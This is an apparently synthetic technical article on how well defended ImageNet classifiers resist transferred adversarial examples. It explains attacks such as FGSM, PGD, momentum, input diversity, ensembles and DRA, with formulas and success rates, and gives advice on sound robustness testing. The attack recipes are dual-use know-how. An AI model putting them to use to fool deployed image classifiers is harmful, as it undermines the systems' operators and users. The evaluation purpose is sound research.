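# How well defended ImageNet classifiers resist transferred adversarial examples

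## Adversarial examples, transfer and the defences under test

An adversarial example is an image deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they made barely visible changes to assorted photographs and got AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, to label them all as ostriches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year.

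Szegedy and colleagues also found that networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on a separate set of images, misclassified a sizeable share of their altered images, though the effect varied. Examples computed on one small network for reading handwritten digits made a similar network err on 20.3% of them, whereas random noise of greater average strength caused no errors in that second network. The alteration evidently exploits something that the two networks share.

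In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a network they fully control, the source network, and then tries it on someone else's, the target network. The targets here are defended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier with weights $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a probability for every category. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly that output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it:

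$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A network's loss is about 0.1 when it gives the right category a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

An attack adjusts the image to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the same algorithm used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, so finding it takes very little compute for anyone who has the weights.

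The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise they could fool a classifier by replacing the image with a different one. The most common limit is $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which caps the change to any single pixel value at $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

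### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack that uses this gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient and ignores its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the gradient determines whether each pixel should get brighter or darker, and then all the pixels shift at once. They add that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that would succeed.

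To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues start from a single linear unit with weight vector $w$, which responds to an image $x$ with $w^\top x$. A perturbation $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the response by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the budget $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by only 1/255, the response still shifts by about 5.9. Random signs with the same budget mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.015, which is why a classifier can tolerate visible noise but fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

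The paper's hypothesis is that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply. Its best-known demonstration supports this. One step with $\epsilon = 0.007$ changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, from panda to gibbon.

One step follows the slope at the original image and ignores how the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

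$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which after every step moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. The attacker also keeps all values within the range of a valid image. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss. It often starts from a random point inside the budget; the version that starts from the clean image is usually called iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

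Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the default white-box test with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. Although the loss surface is complicated, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other such attacks. Their evidence comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, so applying the conjecture to ImageNet is an assumption. The conjecture also concerns the network whose gradients the attacker follows, and does not imply that PGD finds the examples most likely to fool a different network.

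### What the attacker has, and what the attacker wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. NIST counts any defence as part of what the attacker knows, and treats white-box attacks as the way to examine the worst case.

A query-based attack needs the target model's outputs but not its weights. The attacker submits images and uses the outputs to search for a change that causes a misclassification. Some of these attacks use the model's confidence scores, while others use only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

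A transferred attack uses neither the target's weights nor its outputs. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the source network and gives the resulting image to the target unchanged. Many papers call both query-based and transferred attacks "black-box", so a claim of black-box robustness means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested. In a hybrid attack, the attacker first queries the target to train a source network that imitates it. Because this attack uses the target's outputs, its results should be reported separately from those of purely transferred attacks.

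The attacker's aim matters as much as the access. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two one-step formulas side by side, and they differ by a sign and a label. Instead of climbing the loss for the true label $y$, the targeted version descends the loss for the chosen label $t$:

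$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

Untargeted adversarial examples transfer between networks far more often than targeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five standard networks all classified correctly, attacked each network in turn by running an optimiser on the pixels, and tried the results on the other four. The other networks misclassified the untargeted examples in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Targeted examples made using a single network produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. When the attack was optimised against four networks together, the fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases.

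The images behind those untargeted figures were changed more than a common setting in present-day tests allows. They differed from the originals by a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps, while a budget of 16/255 limits that average to 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes below 2 steps, the examples still fooled the network they were made on but did not transfer well to others.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the perturbation aligning with weights that different networks learn in common. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a network's answer changes, did align. Moving an image along one network's gradient soon took it out of the correct label's region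 in the other networks too. But the wrong labels beyond the boundary differed from network to network, and in the flat slices of image space they plotted, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker who needs one specific label will rarely find it there. The plots cover a single photograph, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

An attack's success on the source network is a poor predictor of its transfer to other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a widely used standard network, with a budget of 16/255. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, another standard network, on 36.5%. A single step of FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The extra steps seem to fit the image to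 peculiarities of the source network.

### Why a defender should care

A classifier's operator can keep its weights secret, hide its confidence scores, limit queries and watch the logs for probing, but none of this stops a transferred attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that the attacker has no suspicious exchanges with the target before sending the finished image, so the operator has little to flag.

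Transferred adversarial examples have fooled a commercial service. Liu and colleagues sent their images to Clarifai, an online image classifier, without knowing its architecture, training data or list of labels, and without having queried it to build the attack. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those computed on several networks together. The researchers judged by eye which labels were unrelated, and the results are for the service as it was in 2016.

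Transfer tests also expose false robustness caused by gradient masking, in which training leaves a network with gradients that don't help the attacker, although damaging perturbations still exist nearby. An attack computed on another network can find them. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, and usually does. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred ones. But *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that networks trained on one-step examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and attributes this to gradient masking. A target's white-box figure is therefore suspect if the target holds up worse against transferred attacks than against white-box ones.

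### The defences

The defences act at different points between the input image and the classifier's prediction, and each is meant to remove something the attack relies on.

Stylised training removes texture as a usable cue by repainting each training photograph in the style of a random painting. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When a standard ResNet-50 chose one of the two objects, it chose the one with the matching shape only 22% of the time. After training on the repainted photographs, called Stylized-ImageNet, it did so 81% of the time. A network that relies on shape might be less sensitive to fine pixel patterns, but these results don't establish that it resists adversarial examples. The distortions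 on which the paper reports better accuracy include noise, contrast changes and filtering, which are not computed from a network's gradient.

Debiased training uses images whose shape and texture conflict, with labels that give credit to both, to teach the network to use both cues rather than depend on either one alone.

Adversarial training teaches the network to label adversarial examples correctly, and the trainer computes new ones as training proceeds. This should remove the network's sensitivity to small worst-case changes. NIST notes that adversarial training is slower and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

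Feature denoising adds blocks that smooth the network's feature maps, the grids of responses that its inner layers produce. A perturbation too faint to see in the image can cause a lot of spurious activity in those maps, which the blocks are meant to remove. These networks also undergo adversarial training, and Zhao and colleagues list them under that heading. Isolating the effect of the blocks therefore requires a comparison with the same network trained without them.

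Purifiers try to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier, which they leave unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tested several, including DiffPure, which had outperformed adversarial training in its developers' own white-box evaluation. They found it vulnerable to some transferred attacks. A ranking of defences by white-box results may not hold for transferred attacks.

NIST names three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the image) and formal verification. Only adversarial training is among the families described above. NIST's assessment concerns strong attackers who know which defence they face. A defence that fails against them can still stop most images that an attacker computed on another network.

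Papers on whether robust ImageNet networks "transfer better" are usually about transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network's features for a new task, rather than whether an adversarial example computed on one network fools another. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) concludes that they do in the transfer-learning sense. A simple classifier using features from adversarially trained networks reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% with features from standard ones.

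## Setting the rules of the test

Two studies from 2026 tested OPS, an attack that computes its gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Both nominally used the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source network, a budget of 16/255, and images from the same public set. Wang, Ge and colleagues fooled ViT, a standard image transformer, on 90.6% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, fooled their ViT on 65.0%. The teams list different step sizes and counted different images, and their networks may have had different weights. The results differ by almost 26 points even without a defence, so a tester has to fix and publish the rules before a figure for a defended network means much.

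### The images

The usual test set comes from a competition that Google Brain organised in 2017 for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they wanted a task for which good classifiers already existed, but with images that were not in any public dataset, so that entrants could not have tuned their programs to them. They collected new photographs, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

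The 1,000 development images became the standard set. Each is 299 by 299 pixels and has a true label and a wrong label for use in targeted attacks. The organisers wanted images that were new, but researchers have now developed attacks on these for nine years. A classifier proposed the labels, so the set probably also leans towards pictures that standard networks classify easily. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, rejects the set because some pictures have watermarks or look edited, and because real photographs vary in size.

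Whatever the set, only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly beforehand should count. Defended networks often make more mistakes on clean images than standard ones do, and a tester who counts every wrong answer after the attack credits the attack with those mistakes too. If a network gets a share $c$ of clean images wrong and a share $r$ wrong after the attack, the attack's real success rate on the images that the network could classify is roughly

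$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

This assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Excluding images that a network already misclassifies can greatly lower an attack's success rate. On the adversarially trained network in the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, one-step FGSM scored 40.0% and I-FGSM 39.7%. VMI-FGSM, a stronger attack that steadies the gradient by sampling around the image, scored only 41.9% on that network, though it raised success on Swin, a standard transformer, from I-FGSM's 15.7% to 53.5%. The small differences between the scores on the adversarially trained network suggest that it gets nearly 40% of the images wrong with no attack. If its clean error rate were 38%, the 41.9% would mean that VMI-FGSM fooled it on about 6% of the images it could classify correctly.

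Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping 500 images that all their source and target networks classify correctly. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes 5,000 such images from ImageNet's validation set, five for nearly every category.

The filter skews the test towards easy images, and a single inaccurate network can remove many images from the test for all the others. The tester should therefore publish each network's clean accuracy beside its attack results, since errors on clean images and errors under attack both affect the classifier's users.

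The number of images also limits how finely a test can rank defences. A success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 images and about 3 with 1,000.

### The budget and the goal

For each batch of 100 images, the competition's organisers drew a budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and passed it to the attacking program. They then clipped any pixel value that went over the limit. This clipping is worth copying because the test then does not rely on the attack's own code to stay within the budget. It also makes sense to save each adversarial image as an ordinary 8-bit file before giving it to the target. Kurakin and colleagues note that rounding pixel values to 8 bits can defeat an early attack that searches for the smallest possible perturbation.

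Most papers now limit the change to each pixel to 16/255, but this doesn't make all attacks equally visible. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks using five measures of visible change, and almost all the attacks altered images more noticeably than plain PGD did under the same limit. An attack that does best at 16/255 may therefore do so partly because its changes are easier to see.

The tester also has to choose between untargeted and targeted attacks. In the competition, the best untargeted attack scored 78.2% averaged over the defences and the best targeted attack scored 40.2%. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. Targeted tests are still useful because they rarely succeed by accident. If a classifier mislabels an image merely because it is hard to recognise, and all 999 wrong labels are equally likely, it will choose the target label about 0.1%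 of the time.

Targeted attacks, however, need many more steps. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis that found researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after a few iterations. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for an attack that directly raises the network's raw score for the chosen label. For one pair of networks, the attack produced that label on 31.4% of images after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) uses the now common setting of 300 iterations, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255.

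### The attack success rate and the normalised rate

For an untargeted attack, the attack success rate is the share of the $N$ test images that the target network $f_t$ gets wrong after the attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x_i') \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $x_i'$ is the adversarial version of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f_t(x_i') = t_i$, where $t_i$ is the label the attacker chose.

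A low transfer rate can mean that the source and target have little in common, or that the target is hard to fool by any route. To separate these, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack run white-box on the target:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{transfer success on the target}}{\text{white-box success on the target}}$$

One comparison used PGD at 4/255 on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained. Examples computed on the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, while examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6%, a fourteenfold difference. But white-box PGD fooled the adversarially trained network on only 32.2% of images, against 100% for the standard one. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 1.2% and 5.6%, so the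 adversarially trained network's general resistance accounts for much of the raw gap.

A weak white-box attack inflates the normalised rate because its success rate is the denominator. P2FA, an attack that disrupts the network's internal features, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.6% of images when computed on a standard ResNet-50 and on 2.0% when computed on the adversarially trained network itself. Its normalised rate is therefore 30%, against 1.2% for PGD, although P2FA transferred on three images out of 500 and PGD on two. A normalised rate means little without the transfer and white-box success rates used to calculate it, and the white-box attack should be the strongest available.

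### What a smaller budget does to the results

Wang, Zheng and colleagues investigated whether defences built in similar ways share weaknesses. They studied adversarially trained classifiers, purifiers, and robust image encoders inside systems that answer questions about pictures, and tested transfer only within each group. They kept their own attack simple, using a version of PGD that averages gradients when the defence is random, so that a clever attack could not explain successful transfer.

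They first tested the rules on undefended networks. They used seven attacks to compute adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50, then tried them on three other standard networks: the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives the average success rate over these three targets.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
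|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

With targeted attacks at 4/255, OPS fell to 0.3% and all the others fell to zero. The source network mattered as much as the budget. Plain PGD, the weakest attack in the table, fooled standard networks on 78.5% of images at 16/255 when computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B.

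Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that tests at 16/255 can overstate transfer. They argue that a perturbation that large may damage the image's content, causing many networks to fail without sharing any particular weakness. They therefore use untargeted attacks at 4/255 as their main test.

Their own PGD result rules out the simplest version of this argument. PGD could also change each pixel by up to 16/255, yet the images it made using the standard ResNet-50 fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time. A large perturbation budget therefore doesn't do much harm by itself, although some attacks may use it to make patterns that hide the object better. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget was cut to a quarter doesn't settle the question, because networks that shared a weakness would also fail less often with a smaller budget.

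Targeted attacks are better evidence, because image damage alone would rarely produce the chosen label. OPS produced it 11.7% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so at least part of its success comes from something the networks share. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports that targeted examples computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on ten non-robust networks in 78.4% to 80.4% of cases on average, depending on the attack. This result makes image damage an unlikely explanation for most of the 78.5% from Swin-B, though it doesn't fully explain that figure, because the attacks were more elaborate than PGD and the source was a different network.

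A tester who suspects that an attack has damaged the images themselves can check by adding random noise of the same size to the original images or, more directly, by asking people to label a sample of the attacked images. If people can no longer name the object, the image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

The targeted column probably understates what an attacker could do. The study lists ten iterations for both targeted and untargeted attacks. With 300 iterations, Wang, Ge and colleagues produced the chosen label on Swin in 84.3% of cases using L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply at each step. The best result on Swin-B in the shorter runs was 4.4%. Some of the zeros also reflect attacks that failed on the model they were computed on. For example, AWT's targeted version at 16/255 produced the chosen label on only 13.6% of images on its source model,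 a ResNet-50. The 4/255 untargeted column doesn't have this problem, since every attack there fooled its source model on at least 94% of images.

A sensible test reports results at budgets of both 16/255, for comparison with the literature, and 4/255, where image damage is a much less plausible explanation for a successful attack. Any targeted attacks should run for hundreds of iterations.

### What the attacker may know

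A transferred attack can still draw on other knowledge of the target, and small differences here can change the result a great deal.

In the competition, attackers could not probe the defences while computing their images, but they could use defended networks as sources. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the winning untargeted attack used eight networks together, four of them adversarially trained. One of the four appears to be the organisers' baseline defence. That baseline kept 77.3% accuracy averaged over all attacks but only 1.9% against the most damaging one. If that attack used the baseline as a source, the 1.9% is close to a white-box result, even though the competition counted it as black-box.

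Training data matters too. Zhao and colleagues follow the usual practice of training the source and target networks on the same public dataset, and they note that researchers have rarely studied transfer between networks trained on different data. A company's classifier trained on private data might resist transferred examples better than the networks in such tests, though the attack on Clarifai described earlier succeeded without knowledge of the training data.

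Wang, Zheng and colleagues allow the attacker one source network, which may belong to the same family of defences as the target. They argue that sharing a family is realistic because a company may keep its system private but use a published method, and anyone can download a model trained with that method. The limit of one source is strict, since a real attacker could combine several. The rules are more generous when the target is a purifier followed by a classifier, because the attacker has the exact classifier and lacks only the purifier. The team did this to isolate the purifier's contribution, but it means that the results for these targets assume an attacker who already has part of the system.

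A published result should name the source network, its training data, any defence it uses, and any components it shares with the target.

### How tests go wrong

Resizing images can make a defence look better than it is. Networks expect different input sizes, commonly 299 or 224 pixels a side, and shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 16 steps and lowers its neighbour by 16, their average stays the same. An attack computed at 299 pixels can therefore lose much of its strength when the image is shrunk for a 224-pixel target, and the tester may credit the defence with the effect of resizing. Wang, Ge and colleagues resize all their images to 224 pixels. If resizing is part of the system under test, the tester can keep it, but should also test the same network on images that skip that step.

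Normalisation causes a similar error. Most ImageNet networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which for the red channel is usually 0.229. If the tester applies a budget of 16/255 after that division, the image itself changes by less than 4/255. For OPS in the table above, that is roughly the difference between 72% and 14%. Skipping normalisation altogether makes the attack look stronger, because the target then misclassifies many clean images and the attack appears to succeed on them. Two quick checks catch most of these mistakes. Each network's clean accuracy should match its published figure, and the largest difference between each saved adversarial image and its original should equal the budget or fall just below it.

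Relying on one weak attack is the more common way to make a defence look stronger than it is. A tester who used only PGD from a standard ResNet-50 would have reported that undefended networks resist 94% of transferred attacks at 16/255.

Averaging over many attacks hides the same problem. The competition ran 107 defences against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks and ranked them by average accuracy. The winner, which used a trained denoiser to clean each image, averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against its most damaging attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. A real attacker would choose the attack that works, so worst-case accuracy is the figure that matters for security. Even this figure can overstate robustness, because it is based on one attack for the whole set of images. If two attacks each fool a network on a different 30% of images, an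 attacker who tries both on every image succeeds on 60%.

An attack can also be weak because the tester stopped it at the wrong time. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of iterations. They found that attacks using momentum, which carry over part of the previous gradients at each step, levelled off within ten iterations and sometimes got worse after that. But stopping a targeted attack after ten iterations can miss most of its successes.

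### Why a failed transfer does not prove robustness

A successful transfer proves that the target has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that these attacks, computed on these sources, did not find one. For example, attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 missed most of the weaknesses of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 above. They fooled it on 0.4% of images at 4/255, while the same algorithm with the same budget fooled it on 32.2% when the attacker had its weights.

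Someone who runs a classifier with secret weights may reasonably care more about the 0.4%. But that figure holds only while attackers lack a better source model, and they may get one if someone publishes a similar network or the weights leak. The white-box figure gives some idea of how much protection would then remain.

The white-box attack must go through the whole defence, including any step that cleans the image. Kurakin and colleagues report that cleaning defences have failed against attackers who knew about them, even though one such defence won the competition. An attack on the classifier alone would not reveal this weakness. Where a defence is random or has no usable gradient, the tester needs a differentiable stand-in for it, or an average over many runs.

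White-box and transfer tests cannot replace each other. Gradient masking can make a classifier look more robust to white-box attacks than it is, so if transferred attacks succeed more often than the white-box attack, the tester should fix the white-box attack before reporting either result.

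## Choosing the source network and the attack

Changing only the source network can greatly change a transfer result. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran the same ten-step attack, with a budget of 16/255, on a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, then tested the resulting examples on four other standard networks. On average, these targets misclassified 44.0% of the examples from the standard source and 76.0% of those from the adversarially trained source, so testing with only the standard source would have understated their vulnerability. Both figures include images that the targets get wrong without any attack.

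### Why a perturbation transfers

The simplest account of transfer needs only the two networks' gradients. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source network's loss with respect to the image and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss. If the attacker adds a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss changes by about $\sum_i g_{t,i}\,\delta_i$, where $i$ runs over the pixel values. One step of FGSM on the source sets $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})$, so

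$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})$$

Take an image with four pixels, where $g_s = (0.4, -0.2, 0.1, -0.3)$ and $g_t = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, -0.1)$.

| Pixel | Source gradient | Change made | Target gradient | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +ε | 0.3 | +0.3ε |
| 2 | −0.2 | −ε | 0.2 | −0.2ε |
| 3 | 0.1 | +ε | 0.1 | +0.1ε |
| 4 | −0.3 | −ε | −0.1 | +0.1ε |

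The target's loss rises by 0.3ε in total. An attacker with the target's own gradient would move every pixel in the right direction and raise the loss by 0.7ε. Pixel 2 accounts for the whole difference, because the attack darkens it instead of brightening it. Agreement in sign matters most at the pixels the target is most sensitive to.

An attack can transfer even if the source and target gradients agree only weakly. Suppose their signs match on 56% of the target's gradient, weighted by size, and differ on the rest. The transferred attack then raises the loss by 12% of what a white-box attack would achieve. With a budget of 16/255, that equals a white-box step of about 1.9/255, roughly the size of the step that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. If all the entries had the same size, the angle between the two gradients would be 83 degrees. The near-right angles that Liu and colleagues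 measured between networks' gradients are therefore compatible with transfer through weak gradient agreement.

The formula also distinguishes two ways a defence can work. It can make the target's gradient small, which protects against every attacker who takes small steps. It can also make the gradient's signs differ from the source's, which protects only until someone finds a better source. The formula is a linear approximation, though, so it may be inaccurate for a step as large as 16/255 on a curved loss surface. It also doesn't show how far the loss must rise before the label changes.

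### Why iterated attacks overfit, and four remedies

The VGG-16 comparison described earlier suggested that extra steps fit the image to the source. The early steps of I-FGSM tend to raise the loss of both networks. Later steps increasingly depend on details of the source's loss surface, where the target's gradient need not point the same way.

Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, observed this when they ran iterated attacks on a ResNet-50 and compared its loss with that of copies whose internal features they had altered slightly. The original's loss rose much faster, and the gap widened as the attack went on. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, compared the PGD perturbations that different sources produce for the same image. The correlation was around zero, even between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152,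 which differ mainly in depth.

Momentum was an early remedy. The attacker keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{g_s^t}{\|g_s^t\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})\right)$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight, and $\mu$ is usually 1, so earlier gradients don't decay. The contributions build up at pixels where the gradient keeps the same sign and cancel where the sign keeps changing. A direction that persists along the whole path is less likely to be specific to one point on the source's loss surface.

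Random resizing and padding, often called input diversity or DI, changes the image on which the attacker computes the gradient. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker shrinks the current image to a fraction of its size, places it at a random position in the frame, and pads it to full size. With a fraction of 0.9, a 224-pixel image shrinks to about 202 pixels. The attacker then adds the resulting change to the unshrunk image. This process does little to strengthen perturbations that work only when they line up with the source network's exact pixel grid.

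Translation averaging similarly aims for a perturbation that also works on shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) describes the usual shortcut, which computes one gradient on the unshifted image and then blurs that gradient with a small kernel. This works because shifting an image shifts a convolutional network's response but leaves it otherwise nearly the same. Blurring also makes the perturbation smoother.

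An ensemble attack raises the loss of several source networks at once. If each network's gradient has a part shared with the others and a part specific to that network, adding the gradients reinforces the shared part while the specific parts partly cancel.

The table shows Liang and Xiao's results as they added these techniques one at a time, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The source is a standard ResNet-50 until the last row, which adds two more standard networks, WideResNet-101 and DenseNet-121. The defended targets were trained with an early form of adversarial training that used adversarial examples computed on other networks.

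| Attack | Standard Inception-v3 | Defended Inception-v3 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 46.2% | 21.6% | 14.1% |
| + momentum | 59.2% | 31.5% | 20.8% |
| + resizing and padding | 89.5% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| + translation averaging | 90.2% | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| + two more sources | 97.5% | 92.7% | 80.7% |

Translation averaging added less than a point on the standard target but about 10 and 16 points on the defended ones. A tester who chose attacks by their results on standard networks would have dropped it. The two extra sources also helped far more against the defended targets. The gains depend partly on the order in which Liang and Xiao added the techniques. The budget also matters. At 4/255, the full combination fooled the defended networks on only 36.5% and 22.3% of images.

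### Changing the source to fit the data or ignore style

Three further methods are directly relevant to defences that alter how a network uses texture. They change the source network, or its input images, so that the attack relies less on features specific to that network.

Zhu and colleagues retrain the source briefly before attacking it. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the network's log-probability for the true label. They would rather follow the gradient of $\log p_D(x \mid y)$, which measures how typical the image is among real images of that category. Moving against this second gradient makes a picture of a frog less like other pictures of frogs, and that should trouble any network trained on similar data. They therefore fine-tune the source to bring the two gradients together by minimising

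$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x\mid y)\right\|^2$$

Nobody knows the true distribution $p_D$, so this quantity can't be computed as it stands. Integration by parts, a step borrowed from generative modelling, removes the unknown gradient and leaves, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

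The first term keeps the network's confidence nearly flat at a real photograph. The second, a sum of second derivatives, pushes that confidence to fall in the directions around the photograph. Computing the sum would take a separate computation for every pixel value, so the method estimates it from one random direction per image. Fine-tuning adds this loss, multiplied by 6, to the usual classification loss for 20 passes over the ImageNet training set. With ResNet-50 on a V100 graphics processor, each pass took eight hours, or about 160 hours in total.

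The method, called the distribution-relevant attack (DRA), then runs ordinary PGD on the altered source. With perturbations limited to 16/255, PGD from a normal ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 on 53.0% of images and the transformer ViT-B/16 on 3.8%. Using the fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised these rates to 98.3% and 58.5%. It also raised targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 2.7% to 94.2%, and untargeted success on Google's commercial image-labelling service from 50.6% to 86.6%. Perturbations from different fine-tuned sources resembled one another more closely than those from normal sources. DRA also did well on defended networks. It fooled one trained on Stylized-ImageNet on 98% of images, compared with 34% for plain PGD.

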